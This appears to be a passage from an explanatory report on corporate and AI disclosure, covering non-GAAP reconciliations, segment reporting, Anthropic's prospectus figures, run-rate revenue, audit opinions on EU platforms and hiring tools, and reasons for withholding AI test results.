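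### The reconciliation rule

During the technology boom of the late 1990s, many companies promoted "pro forma" profits that left out costs they considered unusual. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress set out to stop the misleading use of such figures. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, issued detailed rules in 2003, according to Free Writings (2025), a legal guide.

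One of these rules, Regulation G, covers any *non-GAAP financial measure*, meaning a figure for performance, financial position or cash flow that leaves out amounts the nearest GAAP figure includes. The text in Deloitte's *PART 244 — REGULATION G* requires a company that publicises such a measure to present the most directly comparable GAAP figure with it and reconcile the two in numbers. In documents filed with the SEC, the GAAP figure must also have "equal or greater prominence", according to Deloitte's *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*.

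In the following invented reconciliation, a company turns a loss of $40 million into a profit of $15 million.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net loss (GAAP) | −40 |
| Add back interest | +5 |
| Add back depreciation | +10 |
| Add back pay in shares | +25 |
| Add back restructuring costs | +8 |
| Add back a legal settlement | +7 |
| Adjusted profit | +15 |

A reader who disagrees with an adjustment can reverse it. Many investors treat pay in shares as an ordinary wage, because employees would presumably want more cash if they got no shares. Reversing that adjustment gives an adjusted loss of $10 million. If the company also restructures every year, the restructuring cost is hardly exceptional, and reversing that adjustment too increases the loss to $18 million.

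The table is less helpful about adjustments the company chose not to make. Suppose the net loss of $40 million includes a one-off gain of $20 million from selling an office. The company removed its one-off costs but kept this gain. Without it, the company would have an adjusted loss of $5 million. SEC staff warn against this kind of one-sided adjustment, and against leaving out the normal, recurring cash costs of running the business. They add in *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* that a figure can be so misleading to investors that even a detailed account of every adjustment would not fix it.

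The rule covers only financial measures. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) notes that it does not cover operating figures such as unit sales and customer numbers, although companies do well to define them.

### WeWork's "community adjusted" earnings

In April 2018 the office-sharing company WeWork raised about $700 million in its first bond sale. It had made a net loss of $933 million in 2017. Its loss was $769 million on a common adjusted measure, EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual writing-off of assets). WeWork then also excluded share-based pay, sales and marketing, and even general and administrative costs to reach a "community-adjusted EBITDA" of plus $233 million, according to Global Finance's *WeWork Works Bond Market Despite Unusual Accounting Practices*.

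The last step added back $1,002 million, more than WeWork's total revenue for the year. That revenue was $886 million, based on the expenses and operating loss in a copy of its 2019 prospectus.

Artie Minson, then the company's president, told Axios (2018), in *Digging into WeWork's new financial metric*, that the aim was to quantify its unit economics, meaning whether an individual location makes money once it is open. This is a fair question for a company opening many locations, and restaurant chains publish something similar for their restaurants. But the answer is useful to a lender only if central costs grow more slowly than the number of locations, and the prospectus allows a rough check of that. WeWork's revenue quadrupled between 2016 and 2018, but its net loss went from 99% of revenue in 2016 to 105% in 2017 and 106% in 2018.

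Regulation G did not apply to WeWork in 2018, because the company was private and sold the bonds to professional investors. WeWork still gave both figures and the categories that separated them. Within a day the accounting press was mocking the metric, for example in Going Concern's *Let's All Have a Good Laugh at WeWork's Stupid 'Community Adjusted Ebitda'* (2018). Investors bought the bonds, but WeWork's attempt to sell shares the following year failed.

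### Splitting a company by business line

An adjusted profit leaves out some costs. A company can also hide a loss by combining it with a profit from another business line. In 2013 the SEC brought a case against PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks. PACCAR had reported a 2009 profit of $68 million for its truck segment, but its internal reports showed that trucks had lost $474 million and spare parts had earned $542 million. PACCAR paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

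The $68 million was arithmetically right, but the SEC could bring the case because of SFAS 131, a rule issued in 1997 by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards. Under the previous rule, SFAS 14, companies divided their results by industry and had so much freedom in defining an industry that many large companies reported only one. SFAS 131 took effect for financial years starting after mid-December 1997. Under its "management approach", a company must report the same divisions that its top decision-maker uses to judge performance and allocate money.

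A company may still combine segments that are economically similar, and it need not report a segment separately if the segment has less than 10% of the company's revenue, profit and assets. Managers may measure segment profits in ways that don't follow GAAP, so the company must reconcile the segment totals to its overall accounts. The Journal of Accountancy warned at the time that companies that had always reported a single segment were the most at risk from the new rule.

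#### What companies revealed

Companies had to restate earlier results under the new rule, so the last year under the old rule has two sets of segment figures for each company. Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, collected the restated figures by hand and compared them with the originals. Both sets covered the same business in the same year, so any difference came from the rule.

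Companies reported more segments under the new rule and revealed previously undisclosed information about how they had diversified. Analysts and the stock market already knew part of it, but the release still changed their expectations. Berger and Hann also found changes in company behaviour consistent with closer monitoring by investors.

The number of segments is only a rough measure of disclosure, though. It works well for a company that went from one segment to several. For a company that already reported several, the new rule could raise, lower or not change the number, and the new divisions might be more informative in any of these cases.

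#### Why managers combine segments

Managers might want to hide a weak business from shareholders, who would ask why the company keeps funding it. Economists call this the *agency cost* explanation, because managers are the shareholders' agents but may pursue their own interests. Managers might instead want to hide a very profitable business from competitors, who would rush to copy it, which is the *proprietary cost* explanation. Amazon fits this second explanation reasonably well. When the company first reported its cloud division separately in 2015, the division had an operating margin of about 17%, although some analysts had assumed it was losing money.

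Hidden segments should be unusually unprofitable under the agency explanation and unusually profitable under the proprietary one. Berger and Hann tested this in a second study in 2007, again using the restated figures, by checking whether the hidden segments earned more or less than comparable businesses. The results supported the agency explanation, while the evidence for the proprietary one was mixed.

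Both of these studies relied only on what companies eventually published. Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011), in *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, compared companies' published reports with confidential data that the US Census Bureau collects from individual plants. They grouped each company's plants by industry into "pseudo-segments" and checked whether the company reported each one separately or combined it into a larger segment. Companies were more likely to combine a pseudo-segment when reporting it separately would have been costly for either reason, and when the rules left them more discretion. Both motives mattered for companies that reported several segments, but the researchers found no sign of the agency motive for companies that reported only one.

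The 1997 rule also let companies that organised their segments by product stop reporting earnings by region, and many US multinationals did. *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure* finds that the companies that stopped then expanded foreign sales faster than those that continued, but had lower foreign profit margins and a lower company value. These differences did not exist before the rule changed and did not appear in domestic business, so it is unlikely that the companies that stopped were simply worse run. Because the poor foreign results came after the disclosure ended, the study suggests that managers spent less carefully once owners could no longer see the results. It provides less evidence about whether managers had been hiding an existing failure.

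On balance, the evidence suggests that companies combine business lines to hide weak businesses from owners, but it doesn't rule out fear of competitors as a motive. All of these studies infer motives from patterns, and the harm a competitor might do is much harder to measure than a low profit margin.

The rule requires companies to disclose certain segment figures if top management regularly sees them. *Hidden Figures*, a more recent study, is about companies that leave these figures out.

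### Splitting expenses from 2027

Segment reports divide a company's results by business, but they used to include little detail about expenses. In November 2024 the FASB issued another rule for public companies, which applies to annual accounts for financial years starting after December 15, 2026. For each main expense line, such as cost of revenue or research, a company must show in a note how much was for inventory, employee pay, depreciation and amortisation of intangible assets. It can describe the rest in words.

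This will help less than expected with AI developers, because their largest cost is usually *compute*, the use of the specialised chips that train and run models, and it has no separate category. If a developer owns the chips, their cost will appear under depreciation. If it rents computing power from a cloud service, the cost will fall into the remainder, for which no figure is required. Two developers with identical computing costs could therefore publish quite different tables.

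### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gave the first detailed public accounts of a leading AI developer. The company sold its shares at $83 each on November 18, when the SEC declared the registration effective (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. They showed revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

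Anthropic's prospectus contains several answers to whether the company makes money. The table gives the figures for July to September 2026, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Measure | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,956 |
| Adjusted operating income (Anthropic's definition) | +2,463 |
| Operating loss (GAAP) | −567 |
| Net loss (GAAP) | −23,291 |

Adjusted operating income excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions, which makes it $3,030 million higher than the GAAP operating figure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes about $2.0 billion of the difference to a charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which implies that the other $1.0 billion or so is pay in shares. A reader who regards shares as wages but thinks the donations unusual can exclude only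 the donation charge and get an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion.

Anthropic did not adjust for another large item, the $5.0 billion it spent renting compute at short notice and high prices. It could have argued that this cost was temporary, since it expects to replace these rentals with long-term contracts. Leaving the cost in makes the adjusted figure more credible.

The net loss is the least informative number in the table, even though it is a standard figure. Of the $23.3 billion loss, $21.9 billion came mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Anthropic had become more valuable, so the shares it owed to the lenders were worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. In this case the adjusted figure is a better guide to the business than the GAAP one, and the reconciliation shows why.

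#### The quarter that was missing

In its first filing, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, with its adjusted margin rising from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amendment a week later added the third quarter, when the adjusted margin fell to 15% (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

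Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding the weaker quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days was too short to prepare accounts of the necessary standard and predicted that the next amendment would include them. It did, and investors had the figures for more than two weeks before the shares went on sale.

The gap did affect Anthropic's own "compute efficiency" metric, which is revenue divided by spending on compute. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) took the metric's rise in the first filing, from just under 0.7 at the end of 2025 to 2.08 by the second quarter, as a sign that the business was heading the right way. But in the third quarter compute costs rose 77% and revenue only 47%, so the ratio must have dropped to about 1.7.

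### Run-rate revenue

Until the prospectus appeared, the figure most often used for AI companies was *run-rate revenue*, or annualised revenue, which scales up sales from a short recent period to a full year. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12.

Suppose a company's sales grow by 10% a month and reached $100 million last month. Its run rate, which is last month's sales times 12, is $1.2 billion, but it sold only about $750 million over the past year. If the growth continues, it will sell about $2.35 billion over the next year. If sales instead shrink by 10% a month, it will sell about $650 million. The run rate matches next year's sales only if sales stay flat, which is one of the least likely outcomes for an AI company.

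A company's run rate can be much higher than its revenue for the year. Anthropic announced a run rate of more than $9 billion around the end of 2025, but its actual revenue that year was about $4.6 billion, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg reporting. OpenAI expected about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and a run rate of about $70 billion by the end of that year.

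Shortly before the filing, *Block the IPO* (Scherer, 2026) argued that the public could not trust Anthropic's financial information and that the SEC should stop the sale. The filing made it possible to test part of this argument. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion in July and, by Ehsan's calculation, $71 billion at the end of September. The average is $68 billion, and four times the quarter's reported revenue is $67.8 billion, so the run rate and the accounts agree closely, at least for that quarter. Anthropic's announced run rate can now be checked against its filed accounts, although the quarterly figures were unaudited.

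By the end of October the run rate had jumped to $81 billion. Anthropic warned investors that the figure is not a forecast, that nobody had independently verified it, and that it can include revenue from customers later found to have broken its usage policies. Such customers provided an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in 2026.

#### Gross and net sales

Run rates from different companies may not be comparable either. If a customer buys $100 of access to an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the model's developer can record either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost or $80 of revenue, with the same profit. Anthropic records the full amount, and OpenAI records only its share.

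In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Two months earlier, the press had widely reported $68 billion. A source told reporters that the higher figure included partners' gross sales, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day and that chip and cloud companies fell further. Investors seem to have reacted partly to a change in how revenue was defined.

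Accounting rules do not remove this difference, because they allow gross or net revenue depending on whether the developer or its partner controls the service before it reaches the customer. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, considers either method acceptable if the company is consistent and clear. Investors who tried to convert the two companies' figures concluded that they did not have enough information.

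The prospectus only partly fixed this. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that it does not disclose how much it earns through each or how much it pays them. At a run rate of $81 billion, every ten percentage points of marketplace revenue that the partners keep would reduce the net run rate by at least $3 billion. Amazon's accounts don't fill the gap, because Amazon reports its cloud division as one segment and does not disclose how much of its revenue comes from Anthropic.

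### False claims about AI

Securities law also covers claims that don't involve accounting figures. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments, but the company did not have that ability. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

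In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that the product removed the need for people to take orders, when most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's financial condition.

Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. According to prosecutors, Saniger claimed that AI completed more than 90% of purchases without human help, when the true rate was effectively zero and contractors filled in the orders by hand. An investor could not have checked that percentage without the purchase records.

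A prospectus carries more legal risk than a system card because buyers of the shares can sue the company over a material false statement in it without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Anthropic's amended prospectus added a warning that internal estimates indicate the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Its February risk report had barely addressed that kind of speed-up.

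But legal risk does not necessarily produce clear disclosure. The risk section of Anthropic's first filing is about 94 pages long, because a company that lists every possible danger is harder to sue. Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

### Applying the method to AI tests

A developer could reconcile a test score the way a company reconciles a profit. If the company in the invented refusal test left out the tenth language as "experimental", the reconciliation would need three lines.

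| | Requests | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 900 | 882 | 98.0% |
| Add back the "experimental" language | 100 | 70 | 70.0% |
| Full test | 1,000 | 952 | 95.2% |

A reader could then reject the exclusion, just as an investor can reject a company's choice to add share-based pay back to its profits. The same method would suit scores that depend on the number of attempts, or on how refusals are treated in biology tests.

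But the company in this example also wrote the full test. A company cannot choose what counts as a GAAP net loss, and its accounts must include all its transactions, which an outside auditor checks. An AI developer can run ten tests and reconcile only the one it likes. Because AI developers have no agreed standard measure of safety, a reconciliation could show what a developer left out of a test, but not whether the test was badly chosen. PACCAR's profits from parts and trucks also add up to its reported profit, whereas a virology score and a hacking score have no meaningful total.

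The management approach needs no standard measure, so it may transfer better. A law could require a company to publish results for whatever groups its own managers review. Under such a rule, Meta would probably have had to publish its researchers' internal comparison of teenagers and adults. Managers could avoid the duty by not asking for the breakdown, but they would then know less about their own products.

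Strauss and O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, think common definitions are possible for some AI figures. The SEC already requires oil and gas companies to report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average production cost, using the same definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly propose the same for tokens, the units developers use to set charges. Anthropic's filing gives neither the number of tokens its models processed nor the revenue and cost per token. Companies would first need a common definition of a token, because developers divide text differently, so the same page can contain more tokens for one model than for another.

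## Audit opinions: who signs the conclusion

A company's outside auditor reads its invoices, contracts and bank records, then publishes a short report that includes almost none of them. The main part of the report is the *audit opinion*, one sentence on whether the accounts are sound. That sentence is conclusory, but the person who signs it works for another firm and has seen the evidence. The European Union now requires similar opinions on the largest online platforms, and some auditors of hiring tools in New York issue them voluntarily.

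### What goes into an opinion

An auditor first needs *criteria*, the rules for judging the company's accounts, which in the US are GAAP. The auditor then collects *evidence*, usually by checking a sample of records, because a large company has too many to read them all.

*Materiality* is the size of error that would matter to someone relying on the accounts. Auditors often start from 5% of pre-tax profit. If a company reports a pre-tax profit of $400 million, its auditor might accept errors of up to $20 million in total, so the company could receive a clean opinion even if its true profit were $385 million.

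The *level of assurance* is how sure the auditor must be. For platform audits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires *reasonable assurance*, which it describes as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence. Under the weaker *limited assurance*, auditors report only that they found nothing to suggest a serious error.

Auditors traditionally treat the risk of a wrong opinion as the product of three risks: that an error arises, that the company's own controls miss it, and that the auditor's tests miss it. If the first is 60% and the second is 50%, an auditor who accepts a 5% overall risk needs tests that miss such an error at most about 17% of the time (0.05 / (0.6 × 0.5)). The EU rules list the same three risks but set no percentages.

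Readers also need the sample size to judge how much assurance an audit opinion gives. If an auditor checks 25 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. After 300 decisions without a mistake, the upper limit is 1%. Either result could support a "positive" opinion.

### Company accounts and critical audit matters

Financial auditors choose from four opinions. An *unqualified*, or clean, opinion means that the accounts are fair in all material respects. A *qualified* opinion makes an exception for a stated problem, an *adverse* opinion rejects the accounts as a whole, and a *disclaimer* means that the auditor cannot give an opinion and must explain why. US investors see little of this range because the SEC generally refuses accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so companies correct them before filing. Almost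 every listed company has a clean opinion in nearly the same words, and investors used to learn from it only that the company had passed.

In 2017 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for the auditors of US listed companies and inspects their work, also required them to describe *critical audit matters*. These are matters that the auditor raised, or had to raise, with the company's audit committee, that relate to a material part of the accounts, and that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. The auditor names each matter, explains why it was critical and how the audit dealt with it, and points to the relevant part of the accounts. Auditors of the largest companies began doing this in 2019, and most others at the end of 2020.

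A typical example is the value of a business the company has bought, which depends on growth forecasts. The auditor might write that specialists tested the forecasts against past results and market data. An investor then knows where the accounts depend most on judgement, but not what range of values the auditor would have accepted.

Studies have found that expanded audit reports have modest effects. *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2023) found no sign that investors learned anything new from a similar British rule from 2013, because companies had already disclosed most of the risks that auditors described. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) found that American companies changed the notes to their accounts that auditors had referred to. The main benefit may therefore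 be that managers explain an estimate more fully when they know the auditor will draw attention to it.

British auditors must also publish their materiality threshold as a sum of money, which American auditors need not do. Readers in both countries get the full accounts with the opinion, so they don't have to rely on the auditor's word alone.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty under the Act, then gives an overall opinion. The auditor may demand access to data, algorithms, test environments and staff, and the platform must not influence the methods or the result.

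The platform has a large influence on the criteria, however. Under the European Commission's rules, auditors should base them on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. For example, if an auditor considers a platform compliant by its own benchmark of answering complaints within 30 days, but thinks 30 days is too long, the conclusion is "positive with comments".

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second year of audits, which covered 23 services. KPMG is an audit firm, so it has an interest in the market for such audits.

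| Result | Overall opinions | Conclusions on single duties |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 (Stripchat) | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 1 (Snapchat) | 15% |
| Negative | 19 | 6% |
| No opinion | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) | Not counted |

The two columns seem to contradict each other because one failed duty is enough to make an overall opinion negative. If an audit covered 50 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, only about one service in 22 would receive no negative conclusions. An overall "negative" therefore doesn't distinguish a platform with one late notice from a platform that ignores the law. The conclusions on individual duties are much more useful, and most auditors now print them in a table.

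#### Where opinions diverged

X received no negative conclusion on any single duty. Its overall opinion was still negative, because the Commission had so many open investigations into the company. Facebook and Instagram were also under many open investigations, but their auditors responded by giving no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think X had done worse than Facebook, but part of the difference comes from how the auditors treated open investigations.

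In December 2025 the Commission fined X over its public archive of advertisements, which lacked essential data and was hard to access. X's auditor had recorded no negative conclusion on the archive duty or any other. The auditor and the Commission may have examined different periods, so the fine doesn't prove that the auditor was wrong.

Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in the first year, but it had the highest share of them in the second, at 23%. Some of that increase may come from how KPMG counted the conclusions. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article, so a single failure could count several times.

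Some auditors included a table of methods, while others did not consistently explain how they had tested each duty. Readers therefore often can't tell whether a "positive" came from checking the platform's written procedures or its actual decisions.

#### Findings that outsiders could not have made

The auditors could investigate why platforms' reports differ from the public database of moderation decisions. They found mismatches between internal data and published reports. They also found that controls covered only part of the process of sending records to the database, which led to duplicate and missing records. Of the audit conclusions on the duty to submit these records, 14% were negative, down from 26% a year earlier. These audits mostly cover an earlier period than the figures Trujillo and colleagues compared, but they make it more plausible that some of the missing records result from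 faults in the platforms' systems.

Platforms must publish the audit reports but may remove confidential information and details that could create security problems or harm users. Regulators receive the complete version. Pinterest, for instance, put "with-Redactions" in the file name of its 2024 report. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists nine reports by the accounting firm EY in its references, including those on Pinterest, Facebook, YouTube and Google Search, so EY's idea of sufficient evidence has shaped a large share of the public record.

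#### Risk assessments in prose

Each of these companies must also assess its own *systemic risks*, such as harm to minors, elections or fundamental rights. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) describes two circles of auditing, with the platform's internal assessment inside and the independent audit outside. The published assessments are mostly prose, and the Act prescribes no common measure of risk.

The auditors were least certain about this duty. On the central requirement to identify and assess risks, 32% of conclusions were positive, 45% were positive with comments and 5% were negative, and in the other 18% of cases the auditor could not reach a conclusion. KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective wording of the Act. An auditor can check that a risk assessment exists, that managers approved it and that it covers the listed subjects. It is much harder to audit whether "medium"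 is the right rating for the risk to teenagers.

The first EU-wide report on systemic risks further summarises these documents. It drew on platforms' own data and on independent research, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The report lists many serious risks but judges the platforms' countermeasures effective, a judgement several steps removed from any measurement of harm.

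### A hiring audit taken apart

New York City's hiring law requires an auditor to calculate impact ratios but not to give an opinion. BABL AI, an auditing company in Iowa, gives one anyway. In November 2025 it reviewed Harver's platform, which scores candidates on personality, cognitive ability and job skills. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) prints some results as numbers, but for others it prints only the word "PASS" beside the whole criterion.

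| What BABL AI checked | What it published |
|---|---|
| Applicants, selection rates and impact ratios by group | Figures |
| Applicants of unknown sex or race | Counts |
| Whether the data represent real applicants | PASS |
| Whether the chosen pass mark is appropriate | The pass mark, and PASS |
| Uncertainty and statistical significance | PASS |
| The reason for any impact ratio below 0.8 | PASS |
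| Who is responsible for bias, and their duties | The committee's name and contact, and PASS |
| List of bias risks, with severity and probability | PASS |

The figures are detailed enough to check, and the tables by sex, by race and by the two combined each add up to 285 applicants once the unknowns are included. Harver counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above the 46th percentile of "the population". About 54% of that population should reach this mark, but 88% of the applicants in the audit did. The applicants must have been much stronger than the population used to set the percentile. The audit still records a "PASS" on representative data, and BABL AI does not publish the explanation for why these applicants were a suitable sample.

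A mark that nearly everyone reaches also pushes impact ratios towards 1. Among men, 88 of 95 were selected, compared with 159 of 187 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.918. But women were twice as likely to miss out (15% against 7%). With so few applicants, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence of bias. BABL AI required this calculation but did not print it. The counts are public, so an outsider can do it.

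The lowest ratio, 0.750, was for men of two or more races. Six of the eight men in this group were selected, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.875. Harver probably gave the small sample as its reason for the low ratio, but only the verdict on that reason is public.

#### What the opinion covers

Harver ran the tests itself. BABL AI reviewed documents, interviewed staff, observed some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data. In its opinion, Harver prepared the bias testing and results "in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria". The opinion covers the testing, and BABL AI adds that it did not certify the platform as "bias-free". A tool with a low impact ratio could pass if the company gave an acceptable justification.

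In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) defend this method, which BABL AI developed. All of them worked for the company. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge their own work, and that reviewing a client's tests is more efficient. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

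The distinction between the testing and the tool is easily lost. Standard Chartered, a bank, has posted a BABL AI audit of pymetrics, another Harver tool, with a cover note for candidates. In the note, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the vendor tells them that the audit's findings ensure "our tools are fair and unbiased". The audit itself includes the usual warning that it did not certify the model as bias-free.

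The note's tables cover 283,256 applicants by sex but only 157,198 by race, and the note doesn't mention that race is missing for at least 126,000 people. It also labels any ratio above 0.9 "No Evidence of Bias". Asian applicants had a ratio of 0.914, with 53.9% selected compared with 59.0% of Black applicants. Chance cannot explain such a gap in groups this large. The gap may have an innocent cause, but it is still some evidence of bias.

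#### No published failures

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one auditor, identifiable from their references as BABL AI, gave "passed" verdicts even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit by this company that recorded any failure.

BABL AI's procedure may explain the clean record. According to the method section of the Harver summary, the auditor drafts the report if the client passes. Clients that fail may fix the problem and try again, or give up, and the public would see neither. An auditor that fails half its clients would therefore publish the same documents as one that fails none. Publishing the number of audits begun, failed and abandoned would show how strict the audits are without naming any client.

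### HireVue's audit of 2020

Even when auditors are candid about an audit's limits, the headline can mislead. HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In 2020, after critics called its algorithms biased, it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The following January, HireVue (2021) announced the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

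ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) does contain those words. It also contains the following limits.

| HireVue's announcement | ORCAA's report |
|---|---|
| "[HireVue] assessments" | Only ready-made assessments for early-career hiring, not those customised for a client |
| A "representative use case" | A use case "not necessarily common or representative", chosen because it was challenging |
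| An audit with a clear conclusion | "Not a comprehensive audit" |
| No mention of how ORCAA checked HireVue's fixes | ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances and did not verify them |

ORCAA chose a hard case, which counts in HireVue's favour because easier cases might have gone better. But the audit was largely a structured conversation with HireVue's staff, a client, advocacy groups and a researcher. ORCAA wrote that HireVue ensures every assessment meets the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, sex and age, but published no selection rates or impact ratios. It also answered "they do" to the question of whether the models predict human reviewers' scores, but gave no figure.

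The report did reveal that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring, often because the answers were very short, and that this happened more to some ethnic groups than to others. HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. There is no public information on whether those candidates then got better or worse scores. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) asked whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are merely good publicity. HireVue's audit seems to have done some of both.

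### Can independence replace the numbers?

Supporters of audit opinions argue that a company can keep its records private if an independent expert has seen them. How well this works depends on the terms of the audit.

| | US company accounts | EU platform audits | BABL AI's audit of Harver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The platform | Harver |
| Who sets the criteria | An outside standard-setter | The auditor, starting from the platform's benchmarks | BABL AI |
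| Who runs the tests | The auditor | The auditor | Harver, with BABL AI reviewing |
| What the company can hold back | Very little | Confidential or sensitive passages | The evidence behind each "PASS" |
| Figures alongside the opinion | Full accounts | Varies by auditor | Counts, rates and ratios |

Cen and Alur distinguish *external* auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from *third-party* auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not. All the auditors in the table are external. Financial audits have some value even though clients pay for them, but financial auditors apply common standards and face inspection by the PCAOB. Platform auditors are at least barred from serving the same client for more than ten years in a row.

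Auditors of hiring tools have fewer safeguards. Lam and colleagues, who sell such audits themselves, write that little or nothing stops auditors from making their audits as easy as possible to pass in order to win business. They also warn of *opinion shopping*, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve. *Auditing Work* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that New York's law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. An auditor could reduce the pressure by taking full payment in advance and keeping the right to publish whatever it finds. METR did not have that right when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

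Honest experts can also disagree. HireVue's rule, as ORCAA described it, treats a sample as robust only if it has at least 400 people overall and 50 in each group. Harver's sample of 285 applicants, 12 of them Asian, would not qualify. Cen and Alur propose treating audits as statistical tests, which requires the auditor to first choose what to presume. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair until the data show otherwise, a small sample helps the company because it can rarely show that the tool is unfair.

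An audit's scope matters as much as its sample size. Galdón-Clavell found five disparities behind the even hiring rate in Barcelona, including salary-related gaps in 15 of 20 sectors. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes cases in which an audit published a rate but left out an already calculated figure that pointed the other way. It proposes nine fields that every audit report should contain, none of which requires demographic data beyond what the institution already holds.

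Another expert can use Harver's published counts to dispute the result for women or the relevance of the sample, but cannot dispute the "PASS" for risk assessment because the risks, their scores and the reasons for them are all private.

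## Reasons for publishing less

Companies have reasons to withhold test results other than hiding bad ones. Some are good, though most of them justify withholding less than companies do.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

The danger of publishing is clearest in tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The log of such a test would contain questions about the hardest steps and any correct answers the model gave. A description of how the testers got around the model's refusals would teach others to do the same. Even a table of scores for each stage of making the weapon could help an attacker choose a model.

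But a reader can check much of a developer's reasoning without the dangerous details. The number of questions, the pass mark, the refusal rate and the scores of human experts are almost useless to an attacker. The danger is a good reason to withhold the log, and perhaps the scores for each stage, but not to replace everything with "the risk is low".

Companies also worry about their competitors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from companies that sell AI to US local governments. One said their company would not write down its methods because "that's our edge". Another pointed out that the public can request government documents, so "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Some vendors could not describe the training data because they had built their products on another company's model and had never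 seen the data.

A competitor could copy a method, such as the wording of a prompt or a way of adapting a model, but would learn little from an error rate. Trade secrecy is therefore a strong reason to withhold training methods but a weak one to withhold results. Training data falls in between, since a list of sources reveals part of the method. xAI has made the trade-secret argument against California's law on training data, so far without success.

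### Small groups

Splitting figures by group can expose individuals. Suppose an audit of a hiring tool reports that it advanced seven of 12 Asian applicants, and seven of the 11 women among them. Anyone who knows the one Asian man who applied can then tell that the tool rejected him. The auditor would have to leave out the women's row as well as the men's, because a reader could otherwise subtract the women from the total.

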